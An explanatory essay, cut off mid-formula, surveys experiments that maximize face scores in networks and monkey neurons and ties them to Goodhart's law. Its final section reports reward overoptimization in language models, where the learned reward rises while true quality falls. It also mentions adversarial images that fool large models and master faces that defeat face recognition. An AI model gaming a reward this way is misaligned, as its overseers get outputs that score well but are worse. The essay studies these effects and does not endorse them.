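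The most common measure for comparing whole collections of images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers run real and generated images through an image-recognition network, then compare the averages of the resulting features and how the features vary together. Identical distributions would have an FID of 0, apart from sampling error, and the best generator that Nierula and colleagues trained reached 4.68. Across versions of the generator, a lower FID generally went with faces that looked more real, but FID gave too little weight to details that people care about, especially badly drawn glasses and unnatural skin. A collection can therefore score well even if some of its faces look wrong. It can also lack something as a whole even if its individual faces look right.

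### The most typical face

In 2022, one commenter offered an ordinary face as the "faciest." A version of StyleGAN2 generated it from a latent vector of all zeros. StyleGAN draws each number in its latent vectors from a bell curve centered on 0, so all zeros is the most probable input.

The zero vector is an odd point to choose, because random draws almost never come near it. A StyleGAN latent vector has 512 numbers, and its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is typically about 22.6. Fewer than one vector in a million is shorter than 19. The zero vector has the highest probability density, but there are vastly more vectors farther out. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but a thousand actual tosses will nearly always give around 600 heads.

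Others objected that the most probable input need not produce the most probable picture, because a generator can stretch some parts of the latent space over a wide range of images and squeeze other parts into a narrow one. For example, a single latent number z drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has a density of 0.40 at z = 0 and 0.054 at z = 2. If the generator spreads the values near 0 over ten times as wide a range of outputs and leaves the scale near 2 unchanged, the output from z = 0 has a density of 0.04, which is lower than the 0.054 for the output from z = 2.

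The image with the highest probability density is likely to be a plain one. Stray hairs, skin texture and background leaves can vary in an enormous number of ways, so each particular version gets only a tiny share of the probability. A smooth face in front of a blank wall has far fewer variants, so it can have a higher density than a typical photograph even if blank walls are rare. If a diffusion model has learned photographs well, its highest-density image should therefore be smoother and emptier than almost all of its samples.

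*Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) looks for an average image, the one that best summarizes a diffusion model's idea of a "doctor", a "cat" or even "intelligence". Averaging the pixels of many pictures gives a blur, since the eyes of one cat land on the ears of another, so the method averages activity inside the network. It starts with 1,000 samples of pure noise. At each of the early steps of noise removal, it averages the activity of a middle layer, which represents broad features such as pose and shape, and adjusts all 1,000 samples to bring them closer to that average. The samples gradually become more alike, first in layout and then in finer details, until they all produce nearly the same sharp picture. A word with several meanings needs a separate average for each, because there is no sensible midpoint between a crane that is a bird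 and a crane that lifts steel.

The resulting pictures look realistic, like the face from the zero vector. Both come from somewhere central, and neither method uses a face score. A network trained to tell faces from teapots learns to score faces higher, but its training doesn't require the score to peak at an average face, or to fall again for images that differ from teapots even more than faces do. If larger eyes raise the score, the highest-scoring image may have enormous eyes, unlike the average face. An ordinary face at the center of a generator's inputs is therefore not evidence against Soares's claim, which was about the highest-scoring image.

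## Experiments that maximize a face score in artificial networks

The search Soares had in mind is a standard technique, usually called activation maximization. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers show a person many pictures and note which ones make a particular brain cell fire most. With an artificial network, a program can build such a picture rather than look for it among existing ones.

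The program takes a trained network, keeps it fixed, and starts from an image of random noise. It computes how much the score would change if each number in the image rose slightly. A color image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 numbers, and the list of these effects is called the gradient. The program then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the score, computes a new gradient, and repeats until the score stops rising. In symbols, each step replaces x with

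x + η∇f(x),

where f is the score, ∇f its gradient and η the size of the step. Nothing in the procedure refers to faces or photographs except f itself.

Researchers usually add some limit on the image, because otherwise a program can often raise the score just by increasing the contrast. Both the limits and the results differ a lot between experiments. The search can stop at a local peak, so none of the experiments below proves that it found the highest-scoring image.

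### A neuron that responds to faces

The best-known experiment on faces supports Grace. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from an internal code, and the frames had no labels showing which ones contained faces. The researchers then looked for the single artificial neuron that best separated 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other pictures. That neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, while calling every picture a non-face would have been correct for 64.8%.

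The researchers searched for the image that raised this neuron's output most, requiring only that the squares of the pixel values add up to 1. The result was a blurry but recognizable face. The requirement fixes the image's overall strength but doesn't rule out static, so the face must have come from what the network had learned.

This was a poor face detector by later standards, wrong on nearly one picture in five. Much more accurate networks have produced far stranger maxima, so accuracy on ordinary pictures is a bad predictor of what the maximum looks like. Here the maximum may have looked like a face because the neuron worked partly like a template. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the best input under this requirement is a scaled copy of the weights, so a detector whose weights look like a blurry face will have a blurry face as its maximum. Le and colleagues did not test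 this explanation, but they did show that the neuron depended on the faces in the videos. When they removed frames with detectable faces and trained again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about as good as a simple filter.

### Static that scores as a lion

The best-known evidence for Soares's view comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They attacked two classifiers, neither of which had a category for faces. One was a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The other was a small network that recognized handwritten digits with an error rate under 1%.

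They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm instead of following the gradient. The algorithm makes random changes to images and keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. In some runs it changed each pixel separately, and in others it changed a formula that computes the color at each position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

| Network | How the algorithm drew images | Median score |
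|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel by pixel | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| Digits | Patterns from a formula | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| ImageNet | Pixel by pixel | 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
| ImageNet | Patterns from a formula | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

People could not recognize most of these images. Even in the least successful runs, the algorithm found images that scored at least 99% for 45 of the ImageNet categories, including static that the network classified as an animal. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which again produced mostly unrecognizable images, with scores of 99.99%.

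The researchers had hoped for recognizable pictures. The formulas could draw them, since visitors to a website had already used the same kind of formula to breed recognizable pictures by choosing the ones they liked. When the algorithm chose pictures by the network's score instead, it kept whatever features distinguished one category from the others. The picture it produced for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball, and the one for "remote control" was a grid of buttons. Many pictures repeated one such feature, and erasing some of the copies usually lowered the score slightly. A person who was told the category could often see why the picture scored well.

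A classifier's percentage compares categories with each other. The network computes a raw number, z, for each category, and a category's percentage is its e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all categories. Static can therefore score 99.99% for "lion" without looking much like a lion, as long as the raw number for "lion" is about 16 higher than for each of the other 999 categories.

Tiny changes to many color values can also add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a raw number is a weighted sum of 150,528 color values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each value by 1/255 in a random direction, which nobody would notice, typically moves the sum by about 0.15. Changing each value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the sum adds about 59. Many real networks behave nearly like a weighted sum when the changes are small, and the gradient points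 to these coordinated changes, which is why following it so often produces images that look like noise.

To teach the network to reject fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues added them to the training set as a separate category, retrained the network, and attacked it again. This did not help with digits, even after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. For ImageNet, one round cut the median score from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the breeding website as fooling images. It had apparently learned to detect pictures drawn by formula rather than what objects such as baseballs look like.

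Combining networks helped less than one might expect. When the algorithm had to raise the average score of three classifiers, it still found images scoring at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. Networks trained on the same photographs share some errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### DeepDream

DeepDream, the Google program one commenter had in mind in 2022, usually starts from a photograph instead of noise. An engineer picks a layer of the network, and the program changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer detects. If a cloud looks slightly like a dog, the program makes it look more like one, which strengthens the detection further. The pictures fill with eyes and snouts, partly because ImageNet contains so many dog breeds.

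The Google engineers also started from noise and aimed at a single category. This worked poorly unless they required neighboring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. With that constraint, they got recognizable bananas and ants. Their dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting them. This error differs from the one in Grace's noseless face because the network's concept of a dumbbell included something that didn't belong, rather than leaving something out. Ordinary tests would rarely reveal it as long as most dumbbells appear with arms.

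DeepDream's strange images only loosely support Soares's argument. The program usually strengthens many features at once, and users stop it when they like the picture, so it doesn't search for the most dog-like image, let alone the most face-like one.

### Searching only what a generator can draw

A generator can limit the search more strongly by making every candidate image. The program adjusts the latent vector z instead of the pixels, and the classifier scores the resulting image, G(z). *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used this method on a close relative of AlexNet, the same kind of network that gave meaningless patterns 99.99% confidence, and produced pictures that people could easily interpret. The search could no longer reach most of the images that the classifier wrongly scored highly, although the classifier itself was no more reliable.

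The generator can still draw odd pictures from odd latent vectors, so some versions also reward typical ones. *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) looks for the z that maximizes

f(G(z)) + λ log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability density of drawing z at random and λ sets how much typicality counts. If λ is 0, the search returns the highest-scoring picture the generator can draw. If λ is enormous and the latent numbers follow a bell curve, it returns the picture from the all-zero vector, the ordinary face that one commenter called the "faciest" in 2022. The two sides of that dispute were describing opposite ends of one formula.

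Even the starting point can make a large difference. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) examines a measure of image quality that is high when a standard classifier labels each of a generator's images confidently and the labels cover many categories. Following the classifier's gradient from random images produced unrealistic pictures that scored 986 out of a possible 1,000, while following it from the outputs of a GAN produced realistic pictures that scored 900.

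A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which should be nearly the same for any two photographs of one person. In *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016) adjusted an image until its embedding matched a given person's. They used a second image as a guide and got realistic, consistent faces.

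### Master faces

A search limited to realistic faces can still exploit a score. Face-recognition systems treat two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, looked for faces that would match as many people as possible. They used an evolutionary algorithm on StyleGAN's latent vectors, with an extra network that predicted which candidates were worth trying.

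Fewer than ten of these "master faces" matched over 40% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection, on each of three leading recognition systems. At least one face in such a set must therefore match more than 4% of the people by itself. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the attack to newer recognition networks, a more racially diverse collection, and systems that also check a face's three-dimensional shape.

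A master face is an adversarial input because it scores highly as a match for people it doesn't depict. It can still look like an ordinary face, since StyleGAN generated it. It could pass a test like Soares's, which checks only whether the image looks human, and would still unlock other people's accounts. The generator restricts the search to plausible faces, which helps if the goal is a plausible face but not if the goal is something plausible faces can lack, such as the correct identity.

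### Classifiers trained against adversarial inputs

Limits on the image leave the score as it was. Adversarial training changes the score. Ordinary training adjusts a network to minimize its average loss (a measure of error) on labeled examples, written E[L(x, y)] for an image x with label y. Adversarial training minimizes

E[max L(x + δ, y)],

where the maximum runs over every small change δ that a person would hardly notice. At each round, the program finds the change that hurts the network most and trains on the altered image.

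In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a common type of classifier this way and then maximized its scores. They started from blurry random images with roughly the right colors and layout for the category, and kept the search within a fixed distance of the starting image. The program produced recognizable animals and objects, and could also turn a crude sketch of an animal into something like a photograph. The categories again came from ImageNet, so the experiment is not direct evidence about faces.

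The weighted-sum example, in which an attacker can lower a real lion's score by 59 with changes nobody would notice, explains much of this. A network trained on such attacks can't rely on faint pixel patterns, because the attacker can cancel all of them at once. It has to rely on features that take large changes to create or remove, like a mane. People see those features too, so a search that raises the score has to produce them.

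Researchers still disagree about what happens in a real network. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two accounts. In one, the network learns more high-level features through adversarial training; in the other, the training mainly keeps the gradient pointing toward natural images. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) treats the classifier's output as an energy, with low energy meaning high probability, and examines how training reshapes the energy around real images. The accounts may well be compatible. Either way, the better gradients have other uses, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that they help guide diffusion models.

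Recognizable pictures can still differ from real photographs. The ImageNet pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading generator, but below the 332 of real photographs. Their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0, compared with BigGAN's 7.4. The Inception Score was probably high because, as Santurkar and colleagues suggest, the pictures are still adversarial inputs in a sense. The search raised one classifier's confidence, which also raised the confidence of the classifier behind the Inception Score. Their robust classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 57% for the AlexNet version that classified static as objects, but its maxima looked much better.

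*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way conflict that still exists between accuracy on ordinary images, resistance to attack, and the ability to generate images. It proposes a training method that aims to achieve all three by bringing real, attacked and generated images to similar energies.

### Large vision models

Better training data and larger networks have not made free searches safe. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) worked with CLIP, a widely used type of network that converts both pictures and text into lists of 512 numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The similarity between the lists can be used to score how well a picture matches any typed description. When they adjusted pixels directly to match a description, they got the usual noise-like patterns. They wrote that adversarial training had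 worked on small collections of images but that no solution had yet emerged for large models. Attacks also carry over between models, and researchers have built images that fool GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

Fort and Whitaker searched the same networks in a different way and got natural-looking pictures, such as a volcano erupting in Iceland or Cambridge on a winter night. They represented each image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single block of color up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together. They also averaged the score over many copies of the image, each slightly shifted and with added noise. They used three versions of CLIP, though one was usually enough. The search took 100 steps and needed no generator or further training.

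The layers change how fast different patterns grow. For example, two neighboring pixels might each have their own number and share a third that raises or lowers both. If the score would rise when both pixels get brighter, a step of size 1 raises each pixel's own number by 1 and the shared number by 2, so each pixel brightens by 3. If the score would rise when one gets brighter and the other darker, the two effects on the shared number cancel, and each pixel changes by only 1. Broad shapes therefore appear before fine noise does. The full-resolution layer can still draw any image, including static, so fooling images remain possible, but the search is more likely to reach a different image first.

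The score could still be exploited. CLIP also responds to text in images, so the search tended to produce pictures containing the written description. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a score for "Optical Character Recognition" to stop this. A picture with the word "volcano" written across it is statistically a natural image, but it depicts a volcano poorly.

Their result also counts against an argument one of Grace's defenders made in 2022, that a network trained only to recognize things doesn't contain enough information to make them. CLIP contains enough information to draw a convincing volcano, but its score isn't reliably higher for that volcano than for noise.

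### The discriminator of a face generator

In 2022, commenters discussed searching for the image that the discriminator of StyleGAN or a similar face generator scores highest. Nobody appears to have published such a search, but a few experiments are similar.

It helps to know what a discriminator's score would mean if training were perfect. For an image x, the ideal discriminator gives the probability

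p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

where p is the density of real photographs and g that of the generator's outputs. Suppose some kind of face makes up 1% of photographs but only 0.1% of generated pictures. Its score is 0.91, while a kind that is equally common in both gets 0.5. So the score measures how underproduced an image is, and a perfectly ordinary face that the generator draws well has nothing special about it. For an image that neither source ever produces, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and training leaves the score open. Almost all possible images are of this sort.

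*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used StyleGAN3's discriminator to rank all the photographs in FFHQ, the collection it was trained on. This amounts to best-of-N with tens of thousands of real faces as the candidates, so the top-scoring images had to be faces, but they were still an odd selection. Scores rose steadily with brightness, and the top 100 included many people with pink hair, which is rare in the collection. The top 100 was 74% White and included no Black people, who were the largest group in the bottom 100. In a second set of 1,043 pictures from Google, men with long hair got lower scores than men with short hair.

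Pink hair might score highly because the generator rarely produces it, as the formula would predict. Rarity wouldn't obviously explain the preference for light skin, since StyleGAN produces plenty of white faces. Grissom and colleagues found that redness raised the scores more than the training photographs could explain, and that the reddest extreme, an atypical color for skin, scored exceptionally high. A search that could change the pixels freely might well make faces brighter and redder, though nobody has checked how far it would go.

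The first step of such a search probably looks like noise. In *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019) computed the gradient for a simpler discriminator trained on celebrity faces and found no recognizable structure. Changing each pixel of a real photograph by at most 1/255 misled the discriminator. When they also trained it on photographs altered to mislead it, the outlines of faces appeared in the gradient, and the generator that learned from the gradient improved.

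As a work of art, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2020, *Amplifying The Uncanny*) froze StyleGAN's discriminator and retrained the generator to make faces that the discriminator scored as fake, the opposite of the usual goal. After 500 rounds, the faces had a red cast, with blue around misaligned eyes. After 2,000 rounds, every latent vector gave nearly the same abstract picture, in which human features were barely visible. Starting from an earlier version of the two networks gave washed-out faces, while a later version gave rectangular noses and mouths. The score depends on which flaws the generator had when the original training stopped, so the image with the highest score may well differ between versions. This experiment doesn't settle the 2022 predictions about frozen discriminators, which concerned training toward "real".

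*Tarsier* (2020) uses a discriminator's score while searching for better ways to enlarge photographs, but limits how much the score can count. The discriminator was trained on few images from extreme latent vectors and is inaccurate on them, so without the limit the search might quickly move toward those vectors.

However, maximizing the score does produce faces for some networks trained to tell real faces from synthetic ones. *Introspective Generative Modeling* (2017) trained a classifier to separate celebrity photographs from synthetic images, made new images by maximizing the classifier's score, added them to the negative examples, and repeated the process. The maximized images came to look like faces. But the search stopped as soon as an image crossed the classifier's boundary between "synthetic" and "real", and according to *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017), good pictures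 typically required a sequence of 10 to 60 networks. In a much smaller test with ten photographs of objects and ten images of noise, *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) trained a discriminator to convergence, with a limit on how steeply its score could change. At each noise image, the gradient of the score then pointed toward one of the photographs.

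Soares's remark is therefore incomplete as a claim about networks, because the maximally face-like image depends on the network, how it was trained and which images the search can reach. It can be a blurry face. For an ordinary classifier searched without limits, it would very probably be a meaningless pattern, judging by the results for lions and baseballs. Soares is right that good performance on photographs doesn't guarantee a good maximum, and Grace's defenders are right that a bad maximum can be avoided. But the people who avoided it knew what a volcano, for example, looks like, so they could see when a result was wrong and add another limit. That method relies on seeing the error, and someone checking a master face by eye would have found nothing to correct.

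## Experiments that maximize the response of face cells and human judges

In 2022 a commenter on Grace's essay guessed that an image that maximized the activity of one person's face-detecting circuitry would look grotesque too. If so, strange maxima also occur in brains, and people can use a concept well even when its maximum is strange. Activation maximization usually follows a gradient, which nobody can compute through a living brain. But an evolutionary search needs only a score for each image, and the firing of a brain cell can serve as that score.

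### A search scored by a neuron

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called XDream. The researchers record from a cell, or a few neighboring cells, in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to complex shapes. A generator trained on more than a million photographs turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. The first 40 images are random gray textures. The monkey looks at a fixed point while each image appears for a tenth of a second, and the image's score is the number of electrical spikes the cell fires shortly afterward, minus its background activity. The program keeps the ten best lists, makes 30 new ones by recombining and randomly changing lists that scored well, and shows the monkey the new set. A run lasts up to 250 rounds, or one to three hours, and tries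 at most about 7,500 different images.

Ponce and colleagues completed 46 runs in six monkeys. The cells' response to the generated images changed significantly in 45 of the runs, almost always upward. They also compared each run's best evolved image with the best of a set of ordinary pictures. The responses to the two differed significantly in 25 runs, and the evolved image got the stronger response in 24 of those.

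The best images from the searches were suggestive rather than realistic. One cell responded to monkey faces, and its search produced a tan area with two black dots side by side and a light patch below. Among 2,550 natural pictures, another cell responded most strongly to monkey torsos and faces. Three separate searches for that cell each produced a brown object topped by a smaller pinkish-brown patch with dark spots. Only a few cells responded more to photographs than to anything the search produced. One of these fired slightly more for photographs of a person who looked after the monkeys, wearing a mask and gown.

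The method searches efficiently, using only a few thousand images. When Ponce and colleagues ran it on an artificial network, most of the evolved images activated their target unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested it more systematically in *XDream* on artificial units, which allow experiments that would be impractical with living cells.

### Six tests of images evolved for face cells

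Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard used XDream to ask whether "face cells", which fire more for faces than for other objects, detect faces as such. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, measured each cell's selectivity as

(f − o) / (f + o),

where f is its average response to faces and o its average response to other objects, both above background. They counted a cell as a face cell if this number exceeded 0.5, which for positive responses means that faces drove it more than three times as strongly as objects. Their main analysis used 39 images evolved for face cells in four monkeys. For comparison, they used 47 images evolved for cells that responded less to faces than to objects.

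Overall, the evolved images drove the face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did, but they drove some cells much more strongly. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above background for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for the images evolved for it.

The researchers then gave people six online tests of how face-like the images were. At least 25 people responded to each image. As a control, the researchers had the generator redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could.

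| Test | Face photographs | Faces redrawn by the generator | Evolved for face cells | Evolved for other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common one-word description | "woman" (21%) | "face" (30%) | "monkey" (14%) | "bird" (7%) |
| Chose "face" when it was one of five options | 97% | nearly always | 44% | 27% |
| Chose a face photograph as more similar than a picture of something else | not tested | not tested | 68% | 56% |
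| Spread of clicks when asked to click on the mouth (0 = all in one place) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Said the image contained a face | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% |
| Average "faceness" rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The images evolved for face cells were slightly more face-like than the other evolved images on most tests, but people did not take them for faces. One-word descriptions of the face-cell images were about as close to descriptions of real faces as those of the other evolved images were, by the study's main measure of word meaning. In the similarity test, people matched the face-cell images with dogs slightly more often than with faces. The generator's style explains only part of this, because people still recognized faces when the generator redrew them.

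Among ordinary pictures, face cells tended to fire more for images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The evolved images produced some of the highest firing rates but received very low ratings. This is what extremal Goodhart predicts. Firing is a fair guide to "faceness" over the pictures a monkey normally sees, but a search for images that maximize firing finds ones for which it is a bad guide.

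The evolved images mostly drove face cells about as strongly as real faces did, not more strongly. The experiment therefore shows that an image that isn't a face can match a face, but not that the best possible image isn't a face. Bardon and colleagues also point out that the cells belonged to monkeys and the judges were human, so a monkey might see the images as more or less face-like than the judges did. People's reluctance to count a monkey's face as a face can't explain much of the result, though, because they rated photographs of monkey faces at least 3.

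### Parts of a face without the face

The images probably look odd because many face cells respond to parts of a face. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic pictures of monkeys. The cells they recorded responded mainly to individual features and showed little selectivity for combinations. If two dark spots on a tan background are enough to make a cell fire, a search that rewards only firing can produce an image without a nose.

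*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* gives further evidence that these cells do not simply register how face-like a picture looks. The experimenters compared the ten least face-like objects in which people sometimes see a face with the ten most face-like ordinary objects. People had rated both groups about 3 out of 10 for face-likeness, but face cells fired more for the first group.

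The appearance of the best image also depends on which images the generator can produce. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same cells, one with a generator that tends to produce textures and the other with BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. In the back part of the inferior temporal cortex, the two searches succeeded about equally often (67 and 65 times out of 106) and reached almost exactly the same firing rates. For one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the BigGAN search ended with a bird-like creature on grass whose neck had a similar curve.

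Wang and Ponce did not choose these cells for responding to faces, but their result suggests that a more realistic generator might also have found convincing animals or people that drove the face cells as strongly as the earlier images did. In artificial networks, however, the texture generator reached higher activations in every layer they tested, including the one that classifies objects. Unrealistic maxima may therefore be more of a problem for those networks than for this part of the brain.

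### Exaggerated faces

Faces also have a simpler route to high scores. Psychologists often describe a face by how it differs from an average face. If m is the average and x a particular person's face, then

m + k(x − m)

is an accurate picture at k = 1 and a caricature when k is larger. For example, if the average distance between the eyes is 62 millimeters and a person's is 66, a caricature with k = 1.5 makes it 68. Classifier-free guidance does the same arithmetic when it exaggerates the difference that a description makes.

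Leopold, Bondar and Giese found in *Norm-based face encoding by single neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* (2006) that neurons often fire more for a distorted version of a picture than for the original. Giese and Leopold (2005) had compared two models with recordings from monkeys and concluded that most of the cells probably respond to how far a face departs from the average. *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons* simulates an experiment by Freiwald and colleagues, who recorded face cells while varying 19 features of cartoon faces. One simulated unit responded most to large irises and eyes set close together.

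*fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston, 2023) reviews later recordings that found a regular pattern. Each cell has a direction in which faces can differ from the average. Its firing rises roughly linearly as faces move further in that direction, falls as they move the opposite way, and doesn't change when faces vary in other ways. As long as this pattern holds, exaggerating a face further in the cell's direction always increases the response. An average face, like the one a generator makes from the all-zero vector, is therefore far from the maximum for such a cell.

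Wang and Ponce searched for images that raised firing, then varied the final image in many directions. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected firing gave a bell-shaped curve and 12% gave a steady slope. After searches that had raised firing only weakly, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a steady slope. Firing can't rise forever, and these results suggest that a steady slope may be one side of a bell-shaped curve whose peak lies beyond the images tested.

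Exaggeration can help people recognize faces. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used a program that draws a face with 37 lines and exaggerates all its differences from the average face. Viewers identified caricatures of people they knew faster than accurate drawings. *Visual Processing of Facial Distinctiveness* concludes that accurate line drawings convey even very familiar faces poorly and that exaggeration improves the likeness. But when the drawings lacked external features such as hair, the version that people judged the best likeness was, on average, the accurate one.

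These experiments measured how well people recognize an individual, not how face-like they find a picture. A caricature can also help people recognize someone without deceiving them. Someone who identifies a politician from a drawing with an enormous nose doesn't conclude that the politician's nose is that big.

### Images made for human brain areas

Elson and colleagues tested whether exaggeration also raises the response of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds more to faces than to objects. Nine volunteers first marked the point at which a gradually exaggerated face stopped looking natural. In a brain scanner, they then saw faces ranging from slightly inside that boundary to far beyond it. The average response of the face areas did not change consistently. Areas that normally respond to objects became more active as the faces grew stranger.

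The flat result comes from only nine people, but one plausible explanation is that an image that is extreme for one cell need not be extreme for the whole area. If one cell's response to a change of size d is 20 + 5d and another's is 20 − 5d, exaggeration increases the first response and decreases the second, and their average stays at 20.

Experiments can also target a whole brain area instead. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used a model that predicts how a brain area will respond to an image, and searched for images with the highest predicted response. The images for the fusiform face area contained recognizable facial elements. When people then saw the images in a scanner, that area responded significantly more to them than to images made for other areas, in two participants. This is a weak test, since an image made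 for an area that responds to scenes is unlikely to excite a face area much, and it doesn't show that the optimized images produce a stronger response than a photograph of a face. *NeuroVolve* (2025) similarly evolves images for a particular person toward whatever brain response the user specifies.

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, the fusiform face area also responded more to cartoon faces, illusory faces and isolated eyes than to ordinary objects. Direct electrical stimulation of the area can distort the apparent shape of a face that someone is looking at. Elson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unusually high activity there produces the impression of a caricature. This stimulation is perhaps the closest anyone has come to the commenter's experiment.

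### Random faces and faces chosen for disagreement

In *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) also used optimized faces to test models of human judgment. They compared six networks that had the same architecture but had learned different tasks, such as identifying people or classifying objects. They asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, and checked how well each network predicted the order. Some people saw randomly sampled faces, and others saw faces that a search had adjusted to make the networks' predictions differ.

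On random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network was significantly better than any other. The best and worst differed by only 0.06 on a transformed correlation scale, compared with 0.26 on the optimized faces. The gap between the best network and the highest score possible, given how much people differ, also grew from 0.14 to 0.25. But when the two faces in a pair pointed in different directions, this gap was 0.50 for random faces and 0.47 for optimized ones. Optimization therefore exposed errors that were not apparent on random frontal faces, but varying the direction of the faces was enough to expose large errors without it.

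Without limits, Guo and colleagues' search quickly pushed the most important features several standard deviations from the average and produced implausible, caricatured faces, so they capped each feature at two standard deviations. For realistic faces made with StyleGAN3, they added a face detector's score to the search objective. They also threw out sets with visible flaws before showing any to participants. A learned face score can therefore help keep the faces realistic when it is only one term in the objective and people check the results.

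### From one cell to a person's concept

None of these experiments was designed to find the image that one person considers most face-like. The picture-breeding website comes closest, though its visitors were not trying to maximize anything in particular.

A person's concept of a face also differs from the response of one cell. In the Kreiman laboratory's tests, people saw images that drove face cells as strongly as real faces did, and about four times out of five they said there was no face. People were harder to fool than a single cell, at least with images made for a monkey's cell. Bardon and colleagues allow that a large population of cells might represent faces as a category even if individual cells respond to parts. A search for images that maximize the whole population's response would have to activate many cells at once, and nobody knows how strange the results would look.

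The results do support part of Turner's argument that an agent need not search for whatever most activates its concepts. A brown blob with spots can activate the cells monkeys use to recognize each other, but monkeys don't seek out such blobs. In the 2022 thread, Turner similarly argued that people don't most want to befriend whatever would maximally activate their sense of a potential friend. However, monkeys are weak evidence about powerful agents because they couldn't run the search that found the blob, which took a laboratory with a generator.

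The same results suggest that copying human judgment more closely may not make a score safe to maximize. A perfect copy of a face cell would respond most strongly to the same odd images as the cell, and a perfect copy of a person's quick reactions would be fooled by whatever fools that person at a glance. This may not matter much for considered judgments about faces. If a network copied exactly how face-like someone finds each picture after a good look, its highest-scoring picture would look like a face to that person, even if it was odd in other ways. Copying someone's judgments of plans gives no such assurance, as the example of the guarded diamond shows.

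## Models trained to score highly: image generators and AI agents

In the 2022 argument, one kind of network made faces and another scored them. The leading language models and image generators are now trained both to imitate and to score highly. Developers first train a model to imitate a huge collection of text or pictures, which gives them a sampler. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Researchers can stop this second stage at any point and examine how training on the score has changed the sampler.

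### A reward that rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in October 2022 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, is the classic measurement of how far a developer can push a language model toward a high learned reward before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge all the answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of its choices. The researchers then optimized for a high score from one of the smaller models and used the gold model to judge how good the resulting answers were.

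They tried both best-of-N, with up to 60,000 answers, and reinforcement learning. Either way, the learned reward kept going up while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gain in gold reward was then close to

d(a − bd) for best-of-N, and

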